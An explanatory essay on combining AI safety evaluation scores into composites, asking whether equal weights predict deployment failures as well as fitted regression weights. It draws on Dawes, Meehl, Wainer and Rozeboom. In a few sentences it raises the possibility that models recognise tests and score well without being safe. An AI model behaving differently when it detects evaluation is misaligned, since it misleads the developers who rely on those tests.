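# Do carefully tuned weights beat equal weights in predicting AI deployment failures?

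## Composite scores, weights and what counts as predicting a failure

Before releasing a model, an AI developer runs safety evaluations, which are sets of test prompts or tasks with rules for scoring the model's responses. One evaluation may measure how often the model writes abusive text on request, another how often it deletes files that a user wanted to keep. The results come on different scales and often disagree, so combining them into a single forecast of the model's behaviour in public use requires deciding how much each test should count. The textbook method is to fit the weights that best predict how earlier models behaved in use. Since the 1970s, however, psychologists have found that equal weights often predict new cases about as well as fitted ones. No published study seems to have compared the two methods on failures of AI systems, so an answer for AI has to come from related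 evidence.

### From three scores to one number

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which describes the company's testing of that model, reports measures that differ in whether a higher or lower score is better. It gives the share of responses to difficult prompts that stay within OpenAI's content policies, and the results of a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. Higher scores are better on both of these, but lower scores are better on the bias test, which compares the answers given to users with typically male and typically female names.

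Suppose a developer has run three tests of this sort on a new model and on thirteen earlier ones. The figures here are invented.

| Evaluation | New model's score | Same score as risk | Earlier models' average | Earlier models' standard deviation | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult prompts | 90% safe | 10% | 6% | 2 points | +2.0 |
| Jailbreaks | 80% resisted | 20% | 30% | 10 points | −1.0 |
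| Bias | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.4 points | +0.5 |

Each score is a *predictor*, a measurement taken before the outcome. The developer first turns every predictor so that higher means more risk, which makes 90% safe into 10% unsafe. It then *standardises* each one by subtracting the earlier models' average and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The new model's 10% lies 4 points above the average of 6%, and the standard deviation is 2 points, so the standardised score is +2. Finally the developer multiplies each standardised score (z) by a weight (w) and adds up the results to get a *composite*:

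composite = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃

With *equal weights* of 1, the composite is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. An average earlier model scores 0, so the new model looks riskier than most earlier ones.

Without the standardising step, the result reverses and the new model looks safer, with raw percentages that add up to 30.8, against 36.6 for the average earlier model. Jailbreak scores span a much wider range than the other two, so they dominate the raw sum even though nobody chose to give them more weight. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes wrote that equal weighting of incomparable variables without standardising them "would be nonsensical", and conceded that he and Bernard Corrigan had not spelled out this requirement in their well-known 1974 paper.

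*Tuned weights* are calculated from past outcomes, usually by least-squares regression, which picks the weights that minimise the total squared difference between predicted and actual outcomes for earlier AI models. Dawes calls the result a *proper linear model*. An *improper linear model* uses weights that nobody has optimised against the outcome. They may be equal, random or chosen by judgement. *Expert weights* are weights that people set according to how important they think each test is.

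To convert a composite of 1.5 into a predicted number of failures per 100,000 conversations, the developer needs a line relating earlier models' composites to their failure rates. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI for single evaluations rather than composites. They fitted a straight line, on logarithmic scales, between earlier models' scores and their rates of misbehaviour in use, then applied it to the next model.

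### What the composite has to predict

The outcome to be predicted is the *criterion*. Here it is *deployment failure*, meaning unwanted behaviour or harm by an AI system in real use, whether or not anyone reports it. Nobody sees every failure, so researchers use incidents or production rates instead. An *incident* is a deployment failure that somebody has reported and recorded. A *production rate* is the share of sampled real conversations or tasks in which a given misbehaviour occurs. Williams and colleagues measured production rates by sampling de-identified ChatGPT conversations and having another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grade the final reply in each. This method can catch failures no user complained about, but it depends on the grader's accuracy and on which conversations are sampled. Their sample left out business customers and OpenAI's coding product. A claim that a composite "predicts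 failures" means little unless we know which measure it predicts, because it might predict production rates well and incidents badly, or the reverse.

Evaluation scores are easy to mistake for failure rates, since both are usually percentages. OpenAI built its difficult prompts around cases its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the resulting error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". From a sample resembling ordinary traffic, it estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs before other safeguards act. For the bias test, OpenAI chose prompts it describes as an order of magnitude harder than normal use, so it divides the result by ten. A hard test can still be a useful predictor even if it exaggerates failure tenfold, provided that the models that do worse on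 it also do worse in use.

### Weights for likelihood and weights for harm

People who argue about weights often mean different things by the word. A *predictive weight* reflects how much a test score helps predict future failures, while a *severity weight* reflects how bad a failure would be. The two often differ. For example, a test for help with weapons might deserve a very large severity weight but almost no predictive weight for the overall failure rate, because such requests are rare.

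Both kinds of weight belong in an estimate of expected harm. Predictive weights help forecast the rate of each kind of failure. The estimate then multiplies each rate by a severity weight and adds the results. Suppose a developer forecasts that a model will insult users 50 times per 100,000 conversations and give lethal medical advice once, and counts the lethal advice as 100 times worse. Insults then contribute 50 units of harm and medical advice 100. If the model actually insults users 80 times per 100,000 conversations, the forecast was wrong. Counting failures can't show that the severity weight of 100 is wrong, though people may dispute it on moral grounds.

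The best-known success of equal weights in public policy is about severity. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet and met fierce opposition. Hammond and Adelman, whose work Dawes describes, got the policymakers to name what mattered to them: stopping an armed suspect, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman proposed equal ones, which settled the dispute. The city adopted a bullet that did better than the old one on every count. But the case is poor evidence that equal weights predict well, because the weights stood for what the city wanted and there was no later outcome to check them against. Also, only eight of the bullets were contenders under any weighting, since each of the others was worse than some other bullet.

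Expert weights for AI evaluations are ambiguous in the same way. A panel that rates a test "very important" may mean that the test is informative or that the danger it tests for is serious. Unless someone asks the panel which it meant, the composite score will mix the two.

### Why fitted weights need new cases

The usual measure of how well a composite predicts is its *validity*, the correlation between the composite and the criterion. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. When regression tunes the weights, it fits them to chance patterns in the data as well as real ones, so the correlation on those same cases overstates how well the weights predict new cases.

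A regression can appear to explain much of the variation by chance alone. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) gives that share as k/(n − 1), where k is the number of predictors and n the number of cases. With three evaluations and thirteen earlier models, it is 3/12, or a quarter, equivalent to a correlation of 0.5. The developer in the example could expect about the same fit from three columns of random numbers.

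Researchers therefore fit weights on one set of cases and compute the correlation on another. This second correlation is the *cross-validity* of the weights, and it is the one that matters for forecasting failures in a model not yet released. The psychologist Paul Meehl made protection against overfitting a ground rule in his 1954 book comparing formulas with clinical judgement. In one study from that book, excerpted in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a crude index based on ratings of first interviews correlated .62 with the outcome in the cases used to build it and .52 in 47 new ones.

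Equal weights satisfied Meehl's rule without any new cases because nobody had fitted them to data. They lose this exemption if an analyst looks at the outcomes before deciding which tests to include or whether each should count positively or negatively, because those choices also let chance affect the result.

### What a correlation of 0.4 is worth

Correlations in this field are modest. A formula for graduate admissions correlated .4 with later faculty ratings, while the admissions committee's judgments correlated .2. A dean complained to Dawes that "twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that the formula explained 16% of the variance in the ratings (the square of the correlation) and the committee 4%, and that he saw no reason to assume anybody could predict the other 84%.

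Applied to AI models, a correlation of 0.4 would mean that a model whose composite is two standard deviations above average should have a failure rate about 0.8 standard deviations above average. The typical error of such forecasts would be only 8% smaller than that of guessing the average every time. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, if two models were picked at random, the one with the worse composite would have the higher failure rate about 63% of the time, or 56% at a correlation of 0.2. A correlation of 0.4 therefore gives a slim edge, but it would still be respectable in predicting parole outcomes, where Dawes and colleagues cite correlations of about .30 for formulas based mainly on an offender's record, and where the ratings of professional interviewers in Pennsylvania never correlated more than .06 with any outcome.

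Correlation also ignores the level of a forecast. If four models fail 10, 20, 30 and 40 times per 100,000 conversations and the forecasts were 100, 200, 300 and 400, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though every forecast is ten times too high. Critics raised a version of this objection in the 1970s, arguing that one needs to know how bad each kind of error is. Dawes replied that most social decisions are comparative, since a university, for example, has a fixed number of places and wants the best applicants. That reply works for universities but less well for a developer with a single finished model, who has to decide whether its failure rate is tolerable. Williams and colleagues therefore score separately whether a forecast gets the direction of change right and how close it comes to the actual rate.

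### Three contests

The oldest comparisons in this literature are between a formula and a human judge. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois, scoring each man by counting how many of 21 factors were in his favour or against him. The count's predictions of failure on parole were right 69% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for two prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists were somewhat better at predicting success, but they also declined to judge an unknown number of doubtful cases. In 1954 Meehl reviewed between 16 and 20 such comparisons, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) later covered 136 studies. The formula did better in 64, the results were roughly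 even in 64, and the clinician did better in 8, in most of which the clinician had more information.

That record is a reason to distrust a release committee that forms an impression from a folder of test results, but it does not settle which formula to use. Of the studies in Meehl's book that combined several variables, seven used efficiently fitted weights and eight used weights set by judgement or some other rough method. Both kinds compared well with clinicians. Grove and Meehl found that weighted formulas did best and that unweighted sums of raw scores did less well, though the standardising step is meant to avoid summing raw scores.

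The debate over equal and tuned weights grew out of a casual experiment described in Dawes's *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972). Dawes asked a research assistant to build 10,000 formulas for each data set with random weights, fixing only the direction in which each variable should count. On average, these formulas predicted better than the human judges in all the real-life examples, and equal weights did better still. Dawes and Corrigan published the finding in 1974 and concluded that to predict well, one must know "what variables to look at and then know how to add". Equal weights also beat regression, scored on new cases, in three of the four real data sets that Dawes tabulated. Tim Harford's *The surprising power of simple predictions* (2026) describes such models as a strong baseline but not always the best method, which is about as strong as the claim should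 be.

The first half of Dawes and Corrigan's phrase is a condition for linear formulas to work. Dawes argued that they work because experts are good at choosing variables and at knowing whether a higher value of each is a good or bad sign. For example, higher test scores are a good sign in an applicant, whatever else is true of them. That knowledge is less certain for AI evaluations. A model may do well on a test because it is safe or because it has recognised that it is being tested, and in the second case a good score need not mean fewer failures in use.

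A new AI model usually has an earlier version, and its developer may know how often that version misbehaved. This allows a comparison that was rarely possible for students or parolees. The *no-change baseline* is the forecast that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the one before it. This baseline needs no evaluations or weights, but it may still predict better than a composite that beats both the experts and the regression. Williams and colleagues compared it with their own method, which replays real conversations with the new model, on 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. On average, their method did no better. Many of the rates had barely changed since the previous release. The baseline cannot predict changes in these rates, so a composite, whatever its weights, could be useful when they do change.

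## Why equal weights lose little even when the best weights are known

Equal weights ignore real differences in how much each test matters. Weights fitted to past failures can capture those differences, but they also pick up chance patterns in the data. Suppose a developer knows the best weights exactly, so chance patterns don't affect them. Equal weights then can't predict failures better than the best weights, and any gap in accuracy comes from ignoring the real differences between tests.

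### The validity of any composite

In this case, the criterion y is a failure rate. The best composite, B, is the weighted sum of test scores that predicts y with the smallest average squared error over all the models the developer cares about, including those not yet built. Then y = B + e, where e is the prediction error.

This error is uncorrelated with every one of the tests. If it still rose with the jailbreak score, say, the developer could raise the weight on that score a little and predict better, so B would not have been the best composite. Now take any other composite C of the same tests, with whatever weights. Because C is a sum of test scores, e is uncorrelated with C too, and C's covariance with y equals its covariance with B. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

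correlation of C with y = (correlation of C with B) × (standard deviation of B ÷ standard deviation of y)

When C is B itself, the first factor is 1, so the second factor must be the validity of the best composite. Call that R, and write ρ for the correlation between C and B. Then

validity of C = R × ρ

This argument doesn't require bell-shaped distributions or a straight-line relation between scores and failures. Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, uses the squared form, where ρ² is the share of B's explained variance that C keeps. R depends on how informative the tests are, but ρ depends only on the two sets of weights and how the tests correlate with each other. A developer can therefore work out how much a disagreement about weights matters without any failure records.

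In this example, three tests predict the failure rate. Each pair of tests is correlated at 0.5, and the true weights on the standardised scores are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The best composite has a variance of 0.58, of which 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01 comes from the separate tests and 0.23 from their overlap. The failure rate has a variance of 1, so R, the composite's correlation with it, is √0.58, or 0.76. Each test's own correlation with the failure rate is its weight plus half the weights of the other two, which gives 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The plain sum of the three scores has a covariance of 1.8 with the failure rate and a variance of 6, so its validity is 1.8/√6, or 0.73. Other weights give the following results.

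| Weights on the three tests | Correlation with best composite (ρ) | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 (best) | 1 | 0.76 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 1, 1, 1 (equal) | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 (reversed) | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 1, 1, −1 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

The best weight for the first test is five times that for the third, yet weighting the tests equally lowers validity by only 0.03 and explained variance by 4 percentage points. Even the best weights assigned in reverse order predict tolerably well, and getting the sign of one weight wrong hurts prediction far more than getting the sizes of all of them wrong.

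### Why different composites agree

Two uncorrelated tests can be pictured as arrows at right angles. Any composite with positive weights is an arrow between them, and the correlation between two composites is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The equal-weight composite is 45 degrees from each test, so the best composite is never more than 45 degrees away from it and ρ never falls below 0.71. The cosine also falls slowly at first, to 0.98 at 10 degrees and 0.94 at 20.

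McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, reports that with two uncorrelated predictors, the correlation ρ between the equally weighted and truly weighted composites is 0.89 if one true weight is three times the other and 0.83 if it is five times. Dawes compares X + 2Y with 2X + Y, which reverses the weights. These composites correlate at 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated and at 0.93 when X and Y correlate at 0.5. The correlation rises because whatever X and Y have in common gets a total weight of 3 in both composites, so they differ only in how they weight the rest.

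With more predictors the outcome depends on three quantities: the number of predictors k, their average correlation r, and how unequal the best weights are. Rozeboom measures inequality by v, the standard deviation of the best weights divided by their mean. For standardised predictors, Rozeboom's approximation comes to

ρ² = 1 / (1 + v² × (1 − r) / (1 + (k − 1)r))

and it is exact if every pair of predictors has the same correlation. In the three-test example v² is 0.30 and the fraction multiplying it is 0.25, which gives ρ = 0.96 again.

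As k grows with r fixed above zero, that fraction shrinks towards zero. Suppose the best weights are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, which makes v² about a third, and every pair of predictors correlates at 0.5. Then ρ is about 0.96 with three predictors and above 0.99 with thirty. This is a version of a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks proved in 1938 in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables*. *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) summarizes it as saying that virtually any combination of a large enough set of intercorrelated predictors yields the same prediction. The result requires that the predictors correlate positively, that each has the right sign, and that the weights do not become more and more lopsided as predictors are added. If all the true weight is on one predictor, adding others makes ρ fall towards the square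 root of r instead of rising towards 1.

The same reasoning explains why equal weights beat the average random formula in Dawes and Corrigan's experiments. Over thousands of draws, random positive weights average out to equal weights, so the equal-weight composite is in effect the average of all the random ones. Dawes shows that when standardised scores each correlate positively with the criterion, their average correlates with it at least as well as the individual scores do on average, because some of their errors cancel. In the three-test example, the tests' correlations with the criterion average 0.6, and their sum correlates with it at 0.73.

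### The flat maximum

Wainer uses an example with one predictor to show that the exact weight matters little. If the best weight on a standardised predictor is 0.9, the prediction explains 81% of the variance. Using any weight from 0.8 to 1.0 instead lowers that by at most one percentage point, because the loss is the square of the error in the weight, and 0.1 squared is 0.01. Bert Green, whose unpublished work Wainer drew on, called this the "flabbiness of regression."

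Decision theorists call this effect a *flat maximum*: options some way from the best one do nearly as well. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) describe it in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, which concerns experiments that pay people for accurate judgements. The payments were meant to encourage the best possible response, but a subject who responded quite differently earned nearly as much. They remark that researchers had rediscovered this "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times".

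Very different weights fit almost equally well, which makes the true weights hard to learn but is convenient for anyone who only wants a forecast. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) argues that this lets people choose among models by how easy they are to build and use. But if an AI developer publishes a weighted score that predicts failures well, that is weak evidence for its particular weights, because many other weights would have predicted about as well.

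### Wainer's theorem and its corrections

Wainer concluded that equal weights did well in the earlier studies because of some property of regression, rather than because the human judges were so bad. The argument relies on a result Wainer named the equal weights theorem, which applies to k standardised predictors that are uncorrelated with one another and whose true weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. According to the theorem, if a forecaster gives each predictor a weight of 0.5 instead, the expected loss of explained variance is less than k/96. Wainer also concluded that unequal weights are very rarely needed when prediction is the only goal, even if the sample is large enough to show that the true weights differ.

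The constant is wrong. With uncorrelated predictors, the total loss is the sum of the squared errors in the weights, so the expected loss per predictor is the average squared distance of a true weight from 0.5. For true weights spread evenly over an interval of width d, that average is d²/12, which is 1/48 for the width of 0.5 used here. Wainer added up the squared distances across the interval but did not divide by its width, so he got half the correct value. The same error makes the expected loss in the one-predictor case five times too small, 0.00067 instead of 0.0033.

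Readers caught the error quickly. Pijl and Nijsse (1977) point out in a footnote that k/96 should be k/48. Their Dutch study, *Een empirisch onderzoek naar de bruikbaarheid van vereenvoudigde gewichten in multipele regressieanalyses*, tests equal weights on school records. Rozeboom credits J. E. Laughlin with correcting the theorem in 1978. McClelland's 1978 report still repeats Wainer's figure of a 2.1% loss for two predictors, which should be 4.2%.

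Even when doubled, the loss is fairly small. Rozeboom's own objection is more serious, because the theorem's assumptions can hold for at most three predictors. Uncorrelated predictors explain a share of the variance equal to the sum of their squared weights, and that sum cannot exceed 1. Weights spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75 have an average square of about 0.27, so four of them would explain 108% of the variance. With three, the best weights explain about 81% and equal weights about 75%, which correspond to correlations with the outcome of 0.90 and 0.87. Few people predicting human behaviour or AI failures will ever have predictors that good.

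Wainer also says that the result holds for any interval of width 0.5, but the same loss matters more when the best weights explain less variance. If the true weights lie between 0 and 0.5 and the forecaster uses 0.25, the expected loss per predictor is still 1/48, but the best weights now explain only 1/12 per predictor. Equal weights therefore lose a quarter of the explained variance, compared with a thirteenth in the original case. The ratio ρ reflects this difference, but Wainer's measure does not. For any number of uncorrelated predictors, ρ² is 1/(1 + v²), so ρ is about 0.96 if the true weights are spread evenly from some value to three times that value and about 0.87 if they start at zero.

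Correlation among the predictors does not necessarily shrink the loss further, although Wainer thought it obvious that it would. Wainer's own formula sums the squared errors in the weights and then adds, for each pair of predictors, twice the product of their errors times the correlation between the predictors. If the true weights vary independently around 0.5, these products average zero, so the expected loss stays at k/48 whatever the correlations. In a particular case, correlation can increase the loss. If two predictors both have true weights of 0.3 and the forecaster uses 0.5 for each, the loss is 0.08 if the predictors are uncorrelated and 0.12 if they correlate at 0.5.

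Yet in this case the true weights are equal, so the equal-weight composite correlates perfectly with the best one and loses no validity. Wainer's measure counts a uniformly too large forecast as an error, even though rescaling would fix it. Rozeboom traces the theorem's problem to this dependence on scale. When loss is measured by ρ instead, Wainer's intuition is right for predictors with equal positive correlations, since the fraction in Rozeboom's formula falls as r rises, but wrong for negative correlations, which increase the loss.

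Pijl and Nijsse tried the method on real data, using achievement tests, intelligence tests, age, father's occupation and similar records to predict which type of secondary school pupils would reach. They compared regression with equal weights for several sets of two or three predictors. The loss from equal weights was usually small, although in two of the regressions it exceeded the corrected bound of about 6%, perhaps because the true weights did not fit Wainer's assumption. Both methods were scored on the pupils used for fitting, which favours regression, so the small losses are good evidence of a flat maximum. Pijl and Nijsse also argued that if equal weights predict nearly as well, it is very doubtful that a regression can show an IQ score matters more than a language test.

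### Where equal weights fail

Wainer's advice was to orient every predictor so that higher values predict a higher outcome, standardise the predictors and add them up. Anyone unsure of a predictor's direction should leave it out. The table above supports this. Adding the third test with the right sign lowers the validity of the sum from 0.75 to 0.73, but adding it with the wrong sign lowers it to 0.57. If the strongest test were reversed instead, the validity would be 0.28. AI evaluations could point the wrong way if some models recognise them as tests.

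Useless predictors reduce validity more gradually. Suppose the developer adds six tests that are uncorrelated with failures or anything else. Tuned weights would set all six to zero and keep the validity at 0.76. Equal weights would give the six useless tests twice the total weight of the useful ones, and the validity would drop from 0.73 to 0.52. A long list of evaluations therefore offers no protection unless there are good reasons to include each one.

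One dominant predictor makes equal weights much less accurate mainly when the other predictors are unrelated to it. If one of ten uncorrelated tests deserves ten times the weight of each of the others, ρ is only 0.58, so equal weights keep about a third of the explained variance. If every pair of tests instead correlates at 0.5, ρ is 0.92, because the nine minor tests carry much of the same information as the major one.

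An average correlation can mislead, though. Ten tests might fall into two families of five, with correlations of 0.6 inside each family and none between the families, which makes the average correlation 0.27. If failures depend equally on all five tests in the first family and not at all on the second, Rozeboom's formula with that average gives a ρ of 0.91. The true ρ is 0.71, because half the variance of the equal-weight sum comes from the irrelevant family. Rozeboom's worst-case analysis covers this situation by comparing how much variation in the scores the first and second main dimensions account for. When the two amounts are nearly equal, true weights that favour one side can give very different predictions from equal weights, however many tests there are.

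Equal weights lose the most when predictors are negatively correlated, because adding the predictors together cancels much of what they measure. Suppose two tests correlate at −0.5 and have true weights of 0.6 and 0.1. The best composite has a validity of 0.56, while the equal-weight sum has a validity of 0.35. Two tests could be related in this way if one measures whether a model helps with harmful requests and the other measures whether it refuses harmless ones, since a model that refuses more often does better on the first and worse on the second.

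In the example, the second test alone correlates with the failure rate at −0.2, even though its weight in the best composite is positive. Statisticians call such a predictor a *suppressor*, which helps by correcting the other test rather than by predicting the outcome itself. A developer who chose signs by looking at each test separately would subtract the second test and get a validity of 0.43. Leaving it out gives 0.55, almost as good as the best weights. Wainer suggested running a regression first to find cases like this, dropping predictors with small weights and low validity and examining any negative weights that persist. That is sensible, but signs and predictors chosen this way need testing on new cases, as fitted weights do.

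McClelland argues that negative correlations are normal when someone has to choose among options. Options that are worse in every respect are easy to rule out, and among those that remain, being better on one attribute usually means being worse on another. Among the bullets that Denver considered, stopping power and low risk of injury correlated at −0.98. For two attributes correlated at −0.93 with true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, McClelland calculates that equal weights capture about 12% of the variance in the true values. The more important attribute alone would correlate with the true values at about 0.98. McClelland accepts the mathematics of equal weights for predicting all cases but objects to applying it to choosing the best one. The distinction applies to AI developers too, because a composite that ranks a wide range of past models well may be of little use for choosing between two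 finalists when one is better on one risk and worse on another.

Newman (1977), in *Differential Weighting for Prediction and Decision-Making Studies*, used computer simulations and found less support for equal weights. Regression predicted new cases better than equal weights except when the true weights were all positive and not far apart and the sample had fewer than about 50 cases. Newman judged this a very restricted class of conditions. The limit on sample size concerns the error in estimating weights, but the other two requirements keep v small, and Rozeboom's formula shows that equal weights lose little when v is small. How restrictive those two requirements are depends on the field. A developer who picks a handful of tests because each has a clear link to failures may well meet them, but one who adds up every available evaluation probably will not.

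Weights can also be approximate without being equal. Rozeboom concluded that for fairly numerous predictors with at least modest correlations, rounding good weights to small whole numbers almost never matters, and that "second-digit precision in item weighting is generally a waste of effort." McClelland suggests weighting attributes by their rank, and recounts a comparison of 24 cars on 11 attributes. Equal weights picked a car worth 59 points by the Automobile Club of Southern California's own weights, while rank weights picked the club's favourite, worth 68. In the three-test example, rank weights of 3, 2 and 1 recover nearly all of the small loss from equal weighting. The order has to be right, however, since reversing them to 1, 2 and 3 gives a validity of 0.68, which is worse than equal weighting.

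## What it costs to estimate weights from data

A developer has to estimate the best weights from how earlier models behaved. The loss from these fitted weights is large at first and falls as records accumulate, while the loss from equal weights stays the same. Fitted weights start to predict better than equal weights at about thirty records for some problems and about two thousand for others.

### How chance gets into the weights

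The three tests with true weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 leave 42% of the variance in failure rates unexplained. Over all possible models, this remainder is uncorrelated with the tests, but over any thirteen it will correlate with some of them by chance, typically at nearly 0.3, positive or negative. Least squares includes these chance correlations in the fitted weights, giving each weight a standard error of about 0.28. The third test's fitted weight is negative about a third of the time, even though its true weight is 0.1.

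These errors distort the results twice. First, they make the fit look too good on the cases that produced it. Brooks and Barcikowski (2012), in *The PEAR Method for Sample Sizes in Multiple Linear Regression*, give the average apparent fit as

R² + (1 − R²) × k/(n − 1)

where R² is the share of variance that the best weights would explain, k the number of predictors and n the number of cases. With five predictors and eleven cases, a true 50% looks like 75%. Second, the errors make predictions for new cases worse than the best weights would give, so the fit there falls below the true R² as well. Brooks and Barcikowski work through a regression with 60 cases and four predictors that appears to explain 40% of the variance. The best weights would probably explain about 36%, and the fitted ones should explain just under 30% in a new sample. Most statistical software reports the 36% as "adjusted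 R²", which still flatters the forecast.

### Dawes's five comparisons

The best-known evidence that estimating weights from data can do more harm than good is a table of correlations that Dawes published in 1979. Its "model of judge" column gives the correlations for a formula whose weights were fitted by regression to the judges' own predictions instead of to outcomes.

| Outcome | Cases | Predictors | Average judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Regression, same cases |
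|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 patients | 11 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades (Illinois judges) | 90 students | 10 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| First-year grades (Oregon judges) | the same 90 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 111 students | 3 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
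| Value of ellipses | artificial | 3 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

In the diagnosis study, 29 clinical psychologists read patients' scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and guessed whether each patient would later receive a diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis. In the grades study, graduate students at two universities predicted the grades of psychology students at Illinois from ten measures, including aptitude tests, college grades and ratings by peers. The Oregon ratings came from faculty members who knew the students, and the predictors were an admissions test, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. The admissions committee's figure of 0.19 is based on only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale.

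The ellipses are weak evidence about real prediction because experimenters made each shape's value depend equally on its size, eccentricity and greyness, so equal weights were bound to do well. The two rows on grades cover the same students, which leaves three real data sets. On new cases, equal weights beat regression in two of them and lost badly in the third.

The obvious difference between the studies is sample size. The diagnosis study had 78 patients per predictor, while the study of grades had nine students per predictor. With 861 patients, regression was as accurate on new cases as on the cases used to fit it, to two decimal places, so estimating the weights from data lost almost no accuracy. But regression did worse than equal weights in the Oregon study, which had 37 students per predictor, also plenty by the usual standards.

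The predictors differed too. Each MMPI score measures how closely a patient's answers resemble those of people with a particular disorder. A very disturbed patient may score high on several scales whatever the diagnosis, so the useful information probably lies in the differences between scales. Equal weights do worst in this situation. They still beat 24 of the 29 psychologists, but none of the psychologists beat the regression.

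### The break-even point

To separate the two explanations, one needs to know how much accuracy fitted weights should lose at a given sample size. Michael Browne published a formula for this in 1975. In the notation used here, the expected squared validity of fitted weights on new cases is approximately

((n − k − 3)R⁴ + R²) / ((n − 2k − 2)R² + k)

Shieh (2009), in *Exact Analysis of Squared Cross-Validity Coefficient in Predictive Regression Models*, checked this formula against exact values and found it accurate except when there are nearly as many predictors as cases. Drasgow, Dorans and Tucker (1979), in *Estimators of the Squared Cross-Validity Coefficient*, simulated samples of 30 to 240 cases and found that an estimator based on the same formula had almost no bias.

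The formula is easier to read in another form. Let s = (n − k − 2) × R²/(1 − R²), which measures how much signal the data contain. Then

share of explainable variance that fitted weights keep = (s + 1)/(s + k)

With one predictor the share is 1, since there is nothing to weigh it against. Each further predictor lowers the share, and more cases or a more predictable outcome raise it. Correlations among the predictors do not enter the calculation. They make individual weights less stable, but the errors in those weights offset one another in the weighted total.

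Equal weights keep a share ρ², where ρ is their correlation with the best composite, whatever the sample size. Setting the two shares equal gives the number of cases at which fitted weights catch up:

n = k + 2 + ((kρ² − 1)/(1 − ρ²)) × ((1 − R²)/R²)

With ten predictors and a ρ of 0.95, regression needs 12 + 82 × (1 − R²)/R² cases to predict as well as equal weights. That is 94 cases if the best weights explain half of the variance and about 750 if they explain a tenth.

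Dawes's rule was that regression needs 15 or 20 cases per predictor to beat equal weights on new cases, or 150 to 200 cases for ten predictors. According to Browne's formula, that is right when ρ is 0.95 and the best weights explain between 30% and 37% of the variance. The rule requires more cases than necessary when the outcome is easier to predict, and far too few when it is harder. Dawes noted that the general answer depends on how predictable the outcome is and on the pattern of correlations. Brooks and Barcikowski suspect that some rules of this kind began with a researcher whose data sets all happened to have an R² near 0.5.

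Correcting each full-sample regression in Dawes's three real data sets for its inflated fit gives a ρ of roughly 0.76 for the diagnoses, 0.94 for the grades and 0.92 for the faculty ratings. By the same arithmetic, the break-even points are about 60 patients, 100 students and 30 students. So regression didn't need all 861 patients to beat equal weights on the diagnoses. Equal weights lost there mainly because they approximated the best weights poorly. The grades, with 90 students, were close to a tie, as the table shows.

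The faculty ratings don't fit this pattern, because with 111 students regression should have beaten equal weights. Even though Dawes fitted the regression weights to only half the sample, they should have correlated at about 0.50 with the ratings of new students, but he reports 0.38. A correlation computed on about 55 students has a standard error of about 0.1, so an unlucky split could explain the gap. The 0.48 for equal weights also seems to come from all the students, which makes the comparison uneven. Drasgow and colleagues warn that splitting a sample can understate how well regression predicts, because it tests weights fitted to only half the data. In one of their simulations, with 12 predictors and 60 cases, splitting the sample suggested that regression would explain 26% of the variance in new cases, whereas weights fitted to all 60 explained 35%.

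For the developer with three tests and thirteen earlier models, fitted weights should have a validity of about 0.71 on the next model, compared with 0.73 for equal weights. Fitted weights would match equal weights at 24 models. These figures assume that the best possible weighting of the tests has a validity of 0.76. If it were 0.4, with the same pattern of weights, fitted weights would have a validity of about 0.3 and equal weights 0.39, and fitted weights would need about 140 models to match equal weights. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, but successive models from one developer share data and training methods, so thirteen of them probably contain less information than thirteen unrelated cases.

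### Why the simulations disagree

Dana and Dawes (2004), in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, compared regression with simpler weighting methods on a larger scale. The simpler methods included equal weights and correlation weights, which weight each predictor by its own correlation with the outcome. They estimated weights from small samples of large real and synthetic data sets, then tested them on the full data. They concluded that regression coefficients "should almost never be used for social science predictions". The exceptions were problems with unusually small errors and samples with more than 100 cases per predictor.

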